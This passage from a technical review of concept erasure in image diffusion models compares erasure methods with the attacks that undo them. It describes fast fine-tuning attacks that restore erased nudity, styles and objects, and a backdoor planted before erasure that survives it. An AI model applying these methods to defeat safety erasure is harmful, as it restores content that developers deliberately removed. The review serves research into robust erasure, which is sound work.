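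- SalUn finds the weights that matter most to the concept and retrains only those.
- EraseDiff treats forgetting and retaining as two linked optimisation problems.

In the celebrity test, the team erased 100 celebrities at once and fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten others. They used an open-source face classifier to check whether prompts with the erased names produced the right faces. In the object test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, fine-tuned on pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters, and scored the results with CLIP. In the character test, they erased Iron Man, fine-tuned on other fictional characters, and used a vision-language model to check whether Iron Man appeared in the images. They generally trained a LoRA adapter, but for UCE they trained all the weights. The table gives the share of test images that showed an erased concept.

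| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Character, before | Character, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
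| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. The classifier recognised 95.0% of the fine-tuned model's celebrity pictures, compared with more than 99% of the original model's. The 250 training pictures showed ten people and contained no information about the other hundred faces, so the erased model must have kept those faces. This is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than recovery with a learned embedding, which can carry part of the concept in its 768 numbers, or the completion tests, in which the original model produced the first sketch.

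Some of the other rows provide little evidence about recovery. Before any fine-tuning, SalUn still drew the erased objects in 83.1% of images, with a margin of 53 percentage points, and SDD still drew more than half of the celebrities. Iron Man's return is less certain because the margins reach 17 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe modest resurgence for MACE on every task, but its object score fell slightly.

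A fourth test used I2P prompts for hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. ESD's rate rose from 54.7% to 84.0%. UCE's rose from 64.9% to 67.0%, but UCE had left most of that content in place.

A method that withstands recovery by learned embeddings may offer no protection against fine-tuning, and vice versa. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a learned word recovered objects from UCE more often than from any other method, but fine-tuning barely changed UCE. Scissorhands resisted learned embeddings best on objects in Beerens and colleagues' tests, but fine-tuning almost completely reversed its erasure.

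The paper describes running all seven methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well, but it reports results for only three. With fine-tuning, ESD's celebrity score rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE's from 0.2% to 0.4%. SDD had hardly erased the celebrities, with a score of 80.4% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not recover Iron Man from the ESD model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile in response to "a photo of an airplane". They counted the prompts on which a model did this after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, for SDD with five objects erased, and the models from three of the seven methods never did it in 2,000 prompts. The comparison does not include the original model, which may sometimes make the same error.

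### What makes resurgence stronger

More training brings back more of the concept, but even a little brings back some of it. The team erased ten celebrities with MACE, then fine-tuned the model with different numbers of pictures and training steps. After only 20 steps with 250 pictures, the classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 12% of images. After 1,000 steps with 50 pictures, it recognised them in 16%.

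With ESD, resurgence rose sharply as the team erased more celebrities or objects, but the number of erased concepts made no noticeable difference for the other six methods.

The team also tested how the choice of layers affects recovery. With ESD, they ran the erasure on the cross-attention layers alone, on all the other layers, and on the whole network. The cross-attention layers contributed most to preventing resurgence, and including the rest of the network helped only slightly more. With UCE, they varied which layers the fine-tuning could change. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter brought back nothing. Fine-tuning the cross-attention layers or the whole network left the celebrity score at 0.4% or below, whether they had erased 5, 10 or 100 people.

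Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE withstands fine-tuning because its formula maps the erased name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". MACE instead edits the words around the name and then fine-tunes the model, and later fine-tuning may undo that step.

The toy UCE edit from the first section suggests another explanation, which the study did not test. When a matrix W multiplies a word's vector c, training on that word changes W only along c. The change affects another word to the extent that its vector overlaps with c. The toy edit changed W from (4, 1) to (1, 1), which reduced the value of the erased word (1, 0) from 4 to 1 and that of its unlisted neighbour (0.8, 0.6) from 3.8 to 1.4.

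Suppose someone fine-tunes on pictures of the neighbour until the neighbour's value is back at 3.8. The smallest change to W that does this adds (1.92, 1.44), which also raises the erased word's value from 1 to 2.92. This recovers most of the erased concept, although none of the pictures showed it. If the erasure had left the neighbour at 3.8, the training would have had nothing to correct and the erased word would have stayed at 1.

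If this explanation is right, resurgence is a side effect of repairing collateral damage. That fits the contrast between ESD and UCE, since UCE did less harm than ESD-u to the other classes in the Imagenette tests. It also fits the finding that ESD's resurgence grew with the number of erased concepts. The explanation predicts that fine-tuning on landscapes would bring back fewer celebrities than fine-tuning on other celebrities. The experiments can't test this, because each "unrelated" fine-tuning set came from the same category as the erased concept (other celebrities, other objects or other characters).

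### From golf clubs to piano keyboards

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, used training pictures that were more or less closely related to the erased concept. They asked GPT-4o for ten concepts related to the golf ball, which ranged from golf clubs, tees and driving ranges to frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. They then used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 50 pictures of each, with negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out.

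The team fine-tuned each erased model on the ten concepts in sequence, testing it along the way. For Van Gogh, they used ten artistic styles instead. In each test, a classifier trained to detect only the concept in question checked 100 images. It found the concept in 98% of the original model's images in both cases.

| Method | Golf ball, erased | After 4 concepts | After 10 concepts | Van Gogh, erased | After 4 styles | After 10 styles |
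|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 54% | 8% | 29% | 44% |
| SalUn | 0% | 35% | 46% | 15% | 56% | 70% |
| MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| UCE | 1% | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% | 53% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Concept ablation | 63% | 63% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 94% |

The results for other concepts look similar. After ESD had erased "dog", the classifier found dogs in 18% of images, and the fine-tuning raised this to 100%. Pikachu went from 0% to 39% with ESD and from 0% to 2% with UCE. Both studies thus find that ESD's erasure is easy to undo and that UCE's mostly holds for objects and characters. Receler also held up well. (Some later methods train against fine-tuning directly.)

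For ESD-u, nearly all of the golf ball's recovery happened during the first seven concepts, and the last three added one percentage point. This is hard to interpret because the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the order once as rising similarity and once as rising distance. If the golf equipment came first, most of the recovery came from closely related concepts and the piano keyboard added almost nothing, as the repair explanation predicts. If the distant concepts came first, four of them were enough for a 34% recovery, and resurgence would be a much more general effect.

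The Van Gogh results are harder to interpret. The training styles included Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism and Expressionism, which share some of his brushwork and colour, so the models may have learned part of his style from the new pictures. This is less of a concern for golf balls, because a model could learn much less about their dimples from pictures of golf clubs and tennis balls.

Neither study of Stable Diffusion includes a model that never saw the erased concept, because retraining from scratch would cost far too much. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain, to examine under controlled conditions reports that language models regain unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on a few examples, even seemingly unrelated ones. The unlearned classifiers got about 50% of the forgotten pictures right. Fine-tuning on only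 the pictures they were meant to remember raised this to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the forgotten pictures is the proper comparison for this jump, because it shows what the same fine-tuning does when there is no erased knowledge to recover.

### A linear model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a diffusion model simple enough for proofs. An image is a list of numbers x₀, and noising turns it into

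x_t = √α · x₀ + √(1−α) · ε

where α is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. A single matrix W makes the noise prediction W·x_t, and training minimises the average of ‖W·x_t − ε‖². The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and the projection P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies along C. The authors count the erasure as successful if P_C W = 0, which means that the model predicts no noise along those directions.

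The gradients of the fine-tuning examples span another set of directions, S. The paper measures the overlap between S and C as

γ = smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S

and derives two bounds:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 · √(1−α) · √γ

‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ 2 · √(1−α) · √γ / (α·λ + 1 − α)

Here ∇L is the gradient, ΔW is the resulting weight change, and λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along C. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the first bound is 2 × 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.14. The second is also 0.14 if λ is 1, and 0.28 if λ is close to 0. The authors conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever S and C overlap, and that a small gradient can change the weights a lot where the images vary little.

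The bounds do not support the claim that any overlap is enough, because a smallest eigenvalue describes the direction in S that overlaps least with C. If C and S are lines 84 degrees apart, γ is 0.01, counting only directions within S. Adding a second direction to S, at right angles to C, reduces γ to zero, although S still contains the line that overlaps with C. The first bound then requires only that the gradient be at least zero, which is always true. γ is also zero whenever S has more dimensions than C. In this model, S always has more dimensions unless C covers the whole space, because each example's gradient contains the random noise ε, which can point in any direction.

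The exact gradient shows what actually happens. Writing Σ_t for the average of x_t·x_tᵀ and I for the identity matrix,

∇L = 2 · (W·Σ_t − √(1−α) · I)

The fine-tuning images enter only through Σ_t. Projecting onto C removes that term, since P_C W = 0, and leaves

P_C ∇L = −2 · √(1−α) · P_C

For a one-dimensional concept with α = 0.5, this has size 1.41, ten times the bound, whatever the images show. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the same result, a correlation of √(1−α) between the model's error and its input along C for any data. The overlap comes from a different lemma, whose proof assumes that two perpendicular components stay perpendicular after projection onto C, which is not true in general. The first bound still holds because γ can't exceed 1, regardless of the overlap.

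In the linear model, therefore, the weights along C start to return even with no overlap, but this does not mean that the model generates the concept again. If the fine-tuning images contain nothing along C, the noisy input along C at α = 0.5 is 0.71·ε, and the best weight is 1/0.71 = 1.41, which predicts the noise exactly. Subtracting the noise leaves an image with nothing along C. The erased model had a weight of 0 there and would have left all the noise in place. Fine-tuning has trained it to remove noise along C, which counts as resurgence in the analysis.

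The proof of the second bound gives only half the stated value, 0.07 instead of 0.14 in the first case above. It also covers only the best single step along the gradient, whereas the paper states the bound for any update.

The linear model also has no prompt, although most erasure methods work mainly by changing the response to one. It predicts that the weights return after any successful erasure, so it doesn't explain why UCE resists recovery. The authors acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to nonlinear models. The experiments are much better evidence than the theory.

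### Fine-tuning on the concept itself

Fine-tuning can also aim to bring the concept back, which is called relearning. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests this on models erased with ESD and UCE, using the ten Imagenette objects and five painters. One of its two attacks is DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a particular thing, such as someone's dog, from a few pictures. DreamBooth adjusts the model's weights to tie the pictures to a rare word. It also trains on ordinary pictures of the broader class, so that the model can still generate other dogs.

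The other attack reverses ESD. For a concept c with a broader anchor c*, such as "church" and "building", it trains the model towards

target = ε(x, c*) + γ · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where γ is now a strength setting. The paper is unclear about which model makes these predictions, and one passage describes them as signals inside the erased model. The one-number example suggests that the original model must make them. With 0.3 for "a painting" and γ = 1, the ESD model's own predictions give 0.3 + (−0.1 − 0.2) = 0, which is no better than the prediction for an empty prompt. The original model's predictions give 0.3 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, close to the 0.5 it predicts for Van Gogh.

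The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object. For the original model, it was 74.9%.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Reversed ESD brought every object that ESD had erased back to about the original model's level or above, including French horns at 100% and golf balls at 95.3%. It was less effective on UCE, where tench, for example, reached only 4.5%. The paper's text gives the UCE average as 59.03%, but the figures for the ten objects average 48.8%. UCE had also resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than ESD.

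Both attacks are quick. Liu and Zhang restored "cassette player" on a single gaming graphics card in about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD. Cassette players are an odd choice for the test because the classifier rarely recognises even the ones the original model generates.

These results are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than concept resurgence, because both attacks give the model information about the concept. DreamBooth can teach a model things it has never seen, so a return of the chain saw may show only that the model learned chain saws again. The classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of the UCE model's images after DreamBooth, compared with 77.3% of the original model's, so the new pictures probably contributed a good deal. DreamBooth also lowered the UCE model's score for golf balls from 68.5% to 15.0%, so the attack can replace what a model already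 draws with something less recognisable.

Liu and Zhang's style scores are hard to use because some are implausibly high. They measured CLIP similarity between each image and a description of the style, and the original model averaged about 0.2. After DreamBooth, the ESD model scored 0.97 for Caravaggio and 0.87 for Rembrandt. By comparison, George and colleagues got 0.35 for the original model's Van Gogh images. The reversed ESD attack returned scores to roughly the original model's level.

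Liu and Zhang support their interpretation with the proposition that a model has not really lost a concept if a small change to its weights, together with a change of prompt, gives an erased image a probability above zero. They do not say how small the change has to be. The condition is also easy to meet, because almost any picture has some tiny probability. The same problem weakened Lu and colleagues' proof about added noise. A useful version of the claim would compare the change needed to restore "church" with the change needed to teach the model an equally detailed concept it had never seen. If restoring "church" took a much smaller change, the erased model would have kept something.

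### The original model as teacher

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, use the original model explicitly. Their method, CSR, needs the erased weights, the original weights and the concept's name, but no outside pictures and no knowledge of how the developer erased the concept. The original model first draws 40 pictures of the concept. The program adds noise to their latents, and the original model makes one prediction for each with the concept's name and one with an empty prompt. Fine-tuning then moves the erased model's prediction for the name towards

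target = ε*(x) + η · [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)]

This is ESD's formula with the sign reversed. In the one-number example, η = 1 gives 0.5, the original model's prediction for Van Gogh. The default, η = 3, gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, guidance turns this into 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.9 = 6.95, compared with 2.45 in the original model. CSR's target is therefore an exaggerated version of the concept, so the fine-tuned model does not match the original.

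The same formula works on FLUX.1-dev, which is a transformer instead of a U-Net. FLUX.1-dev mixes an image latent z₀ with noise ε as (1 − s)·z₀ + s·ε and predicts the velocity, which is the direction from the image towards the noise. The prompt shifts this prediction too, so CSR can scale the shift in the same way.

Tae and colleagues tested six erasure methods on each model. With I2P prompts for nudity and a strict detector, CSR raised the average attack success rate from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX.1-dev. The main results don't include the original models' rates on these prompts, so they don't show how close CSR came to full recovery.

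For styles, the team used 50 prompts per painter and the top-3 measure of the style classifier from the UnlearnDiffAtk study. The erasure methods were ESD, EraseAnything (developed for models like Flux) and ConceptPrune, which removes the neurons most involved in generating the concept.

| Model and erasure method | Van Gogh, erased | Van Gogh, after CSR | Picasso, erased | Picasso, after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
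| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 4% | 36% | 6% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, EraseAnything | 12% | 76% | 16% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune | 12% | 34% | 26% | 76% |
| FLUX.1-dev, ESD | 0% | 12% | 12% | 44% |
| FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything | 2% | 36% | 12% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev, ConceptPrune | 14% | 18% | 10% | 86% |

Picasso's style came back much more strongly than Van Gogh's. On Stable Diffusion, the averages after CSR were 85.3% for Picasso and 48.7% for Van Gogh, and on FLUX.1-dev they were 73.3% and 22.0%. The erasure may have removed more of Van Gogh's style, or the classifier may rarely recognise his style in images from the original FLUX.1-dev, in which case there was little to recover. Settling this would require a row for the original models in the same table.

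CSR also restored physical things, abstract ideas and relationships between people or objects. For physical things erased with ESD, the success rate rose from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion and from 10% to 51% on FLUX.1-dev. Relationships were the hardest to restore, reaching 38% and 42% on the two models.

Tae and colleagues tested how much the 40 pictures matter by replacing them with pictures of unrelated things, while keeping the concept's name and the original model's predictions. On models erased with ESD, nudity then appeared in 10.5% of Stable Diffusion images, down from 33.0% with pictures of the concept, and in 2.8% of FLUX.1-dev images, down from 38.3%. The original model's predictions are apparently most useful on latents that already show the concept. Stable Diffusion's rate was still well above the erased model's 0.7%, while FLUX.1-dev's was about the same as its erased model's.

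CSR takes about 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion and 5 on FLUX.1-dev, and the restored concept then works in any prompt. The prompt searches that the team reran took up to 52 minutes per prompt and did much worse than their original papers reported.

CSR and reversed ESD have the same weakness as tests of what erased models retain, because the original model supplies the concept at every step. Even a model that retained nothing of Picasso's style might relearn it during this fine-tuning.

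CSR's main rival is ReFLUX, the fine-tuning attack on Flux by Jiang, Fan and colleagues. ReFLUX reactivates the attention between the concept's words and the image, guides the velocity prediction towards the concept, and stores the changes in a LoRA adapter. In Tae and colleagues' tests, it raised the average nudity rate on FLUX.1-dev only from 7.6% to 11.4%. On Stable Diffusion, their adapted version of ReFLUX recovered Van Gogh about as well as CSR did, averaging 46.7% to CSR's 48.7%, but on FLUX.1-dev its Van Gogh average was only 14%. Since ReFLUX did worse on the model it was designed for, it may not have been running as intended, so these tests are weak evidence against it.

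Human raters also saw less difference between the two attacks. Twenty volunteers compared images for violence, styles, things, abstract ideas and relationships, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each attack had restored the concept. CSR averaged 4.62 and ReFLUX 4.52, a gap well within the spread among raters. CSR had a larger lead on how well the images matched the prompt, with 4.74 to ReFLUX's 3.89.

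### Backdoors planted before erasure

An attacker can also fine-tune the model before a developer erases the concept. *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled ReFLUX paper, describes an attack called the Erasure Evasion Backdoor. The attacker trains the model to connect a harmless-looking trigger, such as an unusual word, with the concept. Even after a developer erases the concept from the tampered model and checks that its name no longer works, the trigger can still produce it.

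The backdoor paper reports success rates of up to 94% for erased objects and up to 82% for erased celebrities across six erasure methods. The backdoor also worked against the robust methods among the six, which search for other ways of reaching the concept.

The attack requires the developer to start from a model that someone else has tampered with, so a company that trained its own model would be safe from outsiders using it. But the backdoor gives researchers a way to test erasure methods. When a search for the erased concept fails in an ordinary model, the tester can't tell whether the erasure worked or the search was too weak. Planting a trigger gives the tester another known way to produce the concept, so they can check whether it still works after erasure.

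## Erasure methods built to resist recovery

After the first attacks, developers began attacking their models during erasure. They search for an input that still produces the concept, erase the concept for that input too, and repeat. A smaller, later group of methods tries to make the erasure survive fine-tuning.

### RECE

A UCE edit is equivalent to multiplying the text embedding by a matrix before it reaches the original U-Net, so some other embedding may undo it. RECE, which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculates that embedding and then erases it. It starts with an ordinary UCE edit, which turns the matrices W_old into W_new. For a concept with embedding c, it then looks for the vector c′ that minimises

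Σ ‖W_new·c′ − W_old·c‖² + λ·‖c′‖²

where the sum runs over the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Like UCE's own problem, this one has an exact solution. The program erases c′ with the UCE formula, calculates the next c′ from the new matrices, and continues for three rounds for nudity or one for a painter's style. Three rounds take 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and about an hour for ESD.

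The λ term keeps c′ short. In the toy edit with the longer preserve list, the matrix is (1.96, 1.72) and the erased word's old value is 4. The vector (9.5, −8.5) restores that value, but so does the much shorter (1.15, 1.01), which RECE finds when λ is close to zero. If the next edit starts from the current matrix and gives this vector the replacement word's current value, 1.72, as its target, the matrix becomes about (0.72, 1.61). The erased word falls from 1.96 to 0.72, but the neighbour (0.8, 0.6) also falls, from 2.6 to 1.54, although it is on the preserve list. The toy exaggerates the damage because, with only two numbers per embedding, it is hard to change one word without changing others. But Gong and colleagues found that the real model also drew unrelated things poorly without the λ term, and they stopped after three rounds because further ones would have harmed ordinary images.

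NudeNet counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's I2P images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The FID, measured against the original model's images, rose from 1.82 for UCE to 2.82 for RECE. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 33.1% on UCE to 13.4% on RECE. The success rates of the gradient searches fell proportionally much less, from 79.6% to 65.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk and from 80.3% to 64.8% for P4D. One likely reason is that RECE removes one vector per round, while an attacker with the finished weights can search for another. Beerens and colleagues' results on ESD suggest that many such vectors exist.

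### Adversarial training

Developers make image classifiers robust by generating inputs that fool the current classifier and training on them. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to concept erasure by training small added modules, called erasers, against learned prompts. Searching for a prompt at every training step is slow, so *R.A.C.E* (2024) reduces the computation by attacking the text embedding at a single noise level, which was enough to bring the erased concept back.

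*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn and shares several authors with the UnlearnDiffAtk paper. AdvUnlearn alternates between an attack step and an erasure step. The attack step uses P4D's objective to look for a prompt near the concept's name that brings the concept back. The erasure step then applies ESD's loss to that prompt instead of the name. In the one-number example, ESD has moved the prediction for Van Gogh's name to −0.1, but the attack step might find a prompt that still gives 0.45. The erasure step pushes that prediction towards −0.1 too, so the next attack step has to find a different prompt.

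A plain version of this on the U-Net reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%. It also made the images much worse, raising the FID from 18.18 to 26.48, compared with 16.7 for the original model. The team then added a loss that keeps the model's predictions for a list of ordinary prompts close to the original model's, and trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. They report a much better balance between resistance to attack and image quality, and the hardened encoder also works when used in other diffusion models.

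Beerens and colleagues' argument about methods that change only the text encoder applies here, since anyone with the weights can replace the modified encoder with the public original. AdvUnlearn in this form therefore protects a service that accepts only prompts, but not a released model.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) also searches for inputs that bring the concept back and updates the weights to suppress them. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, argue that damage to other concepts comes from the erasure step, which places no limit on how far the concept's representation moves, rather than from the search. They found that robust methods can keep ordinary COCO scenes intact while still harming closely related concepts, such as other people when the target is one person. Their own erasure step stops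 pushing the concept's keys and values away from the old ones once they differ enough, and it requires the new keys and values to keep a set percentage of their similarity to a broader concept.

*SuMa* (2025) tries to limit the same damage by mapping a group of embeddings for the target concept onto a nearby group, so that a garbage truck, for example, becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports roughly the same resistance to attack as STEREO, with better images.

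### AEGIS

AEGIS, from Li and colleagues, keeps AdvUnlearn's attack step but changes what the model learns to avoid. Li and colleagues argue that a concept's name is only one of a cluster of related words, so steering the model away from the name can leave much of the cluster intact. AEGIS therefore learns an embedding intended to be nearer the cluster's centre.

1. The program adjusts an adversarial embedding, a, so that the current model's prediction for a moves closer to the original model's prediction for the concept's name.
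2. It adjusts another embedding, b, which starts out random. Each adjustment brings the original model's prediction for b closer to two others: the original model's prediction for the name and the current model's prediction for the name.
3. It computes ESD's training target with b in place of the name, ε*(x) − η·[ε*(x, b) − ε*(x)], and trains the U-Net towards this target when the prompt is a.
4. It corrects the weight update if the update would carry the weights further from the original model.

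AEGIS corrects the erasure gradient instead of using the usual list of prompts to preserve. For example, suppose two weights have moved from their original values by (2, 0), and the erasure gradient is (−1, 1). A step against this gradient would move the first weight further from its original value. AEGIS adds half of (2, 0) to the gradient, which gives (0, 1), so only the second weight changes. The correction is weak at first so that erasure can take effect, and it grows during training.

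The table gives the success rates Li and colleagues report for three attacks after each method erased "church" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model's FID was 16.70.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70% | 60% | 58% | 20.95 |
| RECE | 62% | 54% | 42% | 18.83 |
| Receler | 56% | 50% | 36% | 19.08 |
| AdvUnlearn (on the U-Net) | 62% | 58% | 30% | 20.32 |
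| STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% | 20.57 |
| Scissorhands | 32% | 6% | 0% | 68.02 |
| AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 |

AEGIS is nearly as robust as Scissorhands without ruining the images. For Van Gogh, it reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success from 36% on ESD to 12%, and the FID fell from 18.71 to 17.25. It worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 16% of prompts and P4D recovered them for 34%.

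The learned embedding b contributes most of the robustness. In the nudity test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 8.45% of prompts against the full method and on 52.11% without b. But all three attacks search for text, and the main results don't include attacks that use learned embeddings or fine-tuning.

### VisualErase: training on pictures

All the methods above search for inputs on the text side. VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, instead trains the model to turn a half-finished picture of the concept into one without it, using no adversarial prompts.

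To erase Van Gogh, the team took 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and layout. This gave 1,000 pairs. During training, the program adds noise to the latent of the Van Gogh picture, z_src, to get z_t = α·z_src + σ·ε. It then calculates the noise prediction that would lead from there to the realistic version, z_ref:

target = (z_t − α·z_ref) / σ

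Suppose the latent is a single number, with z_src = 1, z_ref = 0.4, α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. The noisy latent is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. The original model would ideally predict the true noise, 0.5, which gives back the Van Gogh value, 1. Predicting 1.3 instead gives the realistic value, 0.4.

The program trains two predictions towards this target, one with the picture's prompt and one with an empty prompt. A retention loss keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's. When only the prediction with the prompt was trained, TINA+, a later version of the TINA inversion test, could still recover the style in 66% of cases. Training only the prediction with the empty prompt reduced this to 2%, and training both reduced it to 0%. The retention loss mainly protects quality, improving the FID from 22.0 to 14.7.

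The choice of layers also mattered. VisualErase trains all the attention layers to erase styles. When the team trained only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which UCE and RECE edit, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases. This result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that methods that change only the response to text leave the model able to finish a picture of the concept.

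Xiang and colleagues used seven attacks to try to recover Van Gogh's style after it had been erased. They counted an image as a success when a style classifier ranked Van Gogh first. The table shows four of the attacks.

| Model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 94% | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
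| RECE | 18% | 62% | 64% | 40% | 72% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Zero successes in 50 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The Concept Inversion results are also weak evidence of robustness, because the style appeared in only 8% of ESD's images under this attack, which had succeeded against ESD in Pham's tests. TINA+ comes largely from the same team as VisualErase. None of the seven attacks fine-tunes the model. The FID and caption scores use COCO prompts, so they give little evidence of whether the styles of painters similar to Van Gogh survived.

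### Hardening against fine-tuning

*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning reverses erasure because most methods stop training at an unstable point. The losses in these methods never converge, and an additional loss keeps the weights close to the original ones, so further training on ordinary pictures can pull the weights back towards the original model. The paper demonstrates this with an attack called DiMRA, which runs normal diffusion training on pictures that do not include the concept. In the paper's example, DiMRA brought back Van Gogh's style after SalUn had erased it.

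Their defence, DiMUM, trains the model to memorise other pictures under the concept's prompt, much as the noise-based version of concept ablation does. Because this loss does converge, they expect the model to settle at a new stable point, and they report that the model resists DiMRA better than those produced by earlier methods. The argument is strongest when the attacker's pictures resemble those the model already fits well, and Yuan and colleagues assume the attacker has the retained pictures or similar ones. Fine-tuning on quite different pictures will still move the weights.

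Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, harden a model after another method has erased the concept. They first measured how quickly concepts return without the hardening, using the ten-stage fine-tuning procedure from *The Illusion of Unlearning* with 50 images per stage. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier detected it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's.

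Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after 50 pictures (the paper's labels for its ten checkpoints imply 100). Van Gogh erased with ESD-x did not return at any stage. The authors attribute the difference to the layers involved. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u, and they think fine-tuning needs much more specific information to restore the link between Van Gogh's name and his style, which ESD-x breaks. They also suggest that an object returns more easily than a style because the network stores it in fewer places.

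In the first phase of the hardening, the user lists things that look like the erased concept, such as ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs for a golf ball. The program runs the erased model on these prompts and records the activations that enter each layer. It then finds the directions that account for a set share of the variation in these activations, typically 50% to 90%. In the second phase, the program trains the model for 100 more steps, using the ESD loss for ESD models. It removes the part of each weight update that lies along those directions, so the training strengthens the erasure while leaving the model's response to pearls and eggs almost unchanged.

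| Erased model | Revived at stage | Highest share of images | Revived after hardening | Highest share after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | 6 | 71.4% | No | 28.6% |
| ESD-u, golf ball | 1 | 75% | 4 | 40% |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | No | 19% | No | 14% |
| ESD-x, golf ball | 4 | 55% | 4 | Not reported |
| UCE, Van Gogh | No | 24% | No | 14% |
| Receler, golf ball | No | 20% | No | 25% |

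The paper reports "complete" protection for Van Gogh under ESD-u, where the score peaked at 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold. Most of the golf ball scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 images per measurement, so small differences mean little. UCE had failed to erase golf balls in the first place, with 80% still recognisable, so hardening could not help there. George and colleagues had measured 1% with the same method. The main text gives no measure of image quality after hardening.

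The projection applies only to the defender's 100 steps, and someone who fine-tunes the model later uses ordinary updates. The projection therefore does not provide the guarantee the paper claims, that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The toy edit with the short preserve list suggests what the hardening can do. There, the erased word (1, 0) had the value 1, and fine-tuning on the neighbour (0.8, 0.6) raised it to 2.92. Moving the matrix along (0.36, −0.48) lowers the erased word's value without changing the neighbour's. If this brings the erased word down to 0, the same fine-tuning raises it only to 1.92. In this example, the hardening makes the erased word start lower but does not slow its recovery, which fits the delayed return of the golf ball.

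Visual similarity mattered more than shared category. When the list of neighbours was tennis balls and footballs, golf balls erased with ESD-u returned at stage 2 instead of stage 4.

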